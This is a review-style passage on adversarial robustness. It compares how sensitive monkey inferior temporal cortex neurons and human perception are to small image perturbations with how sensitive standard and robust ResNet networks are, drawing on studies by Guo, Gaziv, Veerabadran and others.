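Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested adversarial images on neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. They recorded from 21 sites, each picking up the activity of a few neurons. Since they could not compute the neurons' gradients, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to predict the responses, attacked that network, and showed the monkey the resulting pictures. They then refitted the network to the new recordings and repeated the process over six days.

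If $r(x)$ is a site's response to image $x$ and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation over ordinary photographs, the site's sensitivity is

$$
\tilde{s}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \big| r(x) - r(x+\delta) \big| \Big] .
$$

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two robust networks. An L2 change of just over 2.5 was typically enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred. The sites may be more sensitive than these results suggest, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an approximate model, while those on the networks used exact gradients.

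The sites even responded to changes of length 1. When people judged whether an original picture and a version altered by this amount were identical, they were right only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If human and monkey eyes are similar enough for this comparison, some changes too faint to notice still reach the late stages of the visual system, so poor eyesight cannot be the only reason people resist small perturbations.

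Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why perception seems robust when these neurons are not. Perception may be less robust than it seems, or the brain may correct the errors by combining many neurons or at a later stage. In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) argue that the robustness of perception as a whole cannot be inferred from the recordings, because recognition may depend on a pattern across many neurons that stays stable when single ones change. The comparison with networks supports this objection, since the robust networks had units less sensitive than the monkey's neurons, but attacks still fool such networks on many photographs.

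New recordings extend the result from single sites to small groups of sites. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, 2025) ran six experiments on three macaques, typically recording about ten sites at a time. They designed nearly invisible perturbations to shift the group's activity in a chosen direction and leave it otherwise unchanged. The intended shift averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended one. Their model predicted larger shifts than they measured, so it still doesn't fully capture how the monkey's brain responds to small perturbations. These experiments make it less likely that the sensitivity is limited to isolated sites, but ten sites are a tiny sample of the cortex, and the experiments measured neural activity, not what the monkeys recognised.

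*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) studied human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It favours robust networks over standard ones as models of these areas. But it relied on existing brain scans, so how these areas respond to the targeted perturbations is still unknown.

### How much unequal access matters

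A transfer attack can miss nearly all of a network's weaknesses. For example, Nakkiran's adversarial examples rarely fooled any network other than their target. People could likewise have weaknesses of their own that perturbations made with networks would not reveal. The experiments therefore do not provide a worst-case figure for people to compare with a network's robust accuracy.

Better access did make the attack on the monkey's neurons more effective. At a budget of 1, the change in response that Guo and colleagues achieved grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, as their model of the neurons improved. They suggest a similar experiment on human recognition, in which researchers would repeatedly fit a model to people's answers and attack the model. This would be slow because a person gives one answer per look instead of exact scores. Detecting a bias of 52% against 50% takes around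 5,000 answers, about as many as the Square Attack's query limit for a whole image.

Unequal access does not explain the whole difference. Veerabadran and colleagues used a transfer attack on both people and a test network, and the network's choices followed the perturbations far more often. In Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's experiment, perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 strongly disrupted a second ResNet-50 trained from different random weights but hardly affected people. These comparisons may somewhat overstate people's robustness, because one ResNet-50 resembles another far more than it resembles a brain. Even so, people clearly resist the perturbations that fool standard networks, but this does not show that they resist every perturbation of the same size.

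The reason for this resistance is unclear. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with enough time may correct errors through the brain's feedback connections, which the attacked networks lack. They also point out that this difference in design could instead keep the attacks from transferring to people. Veerabadran and colleagues add that people learn from richer experience, use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, and perceive scenes in three dimensions. Because people differ from the networks in all these ways at once, researchers cannot learn which difference to copy by comparing the two.
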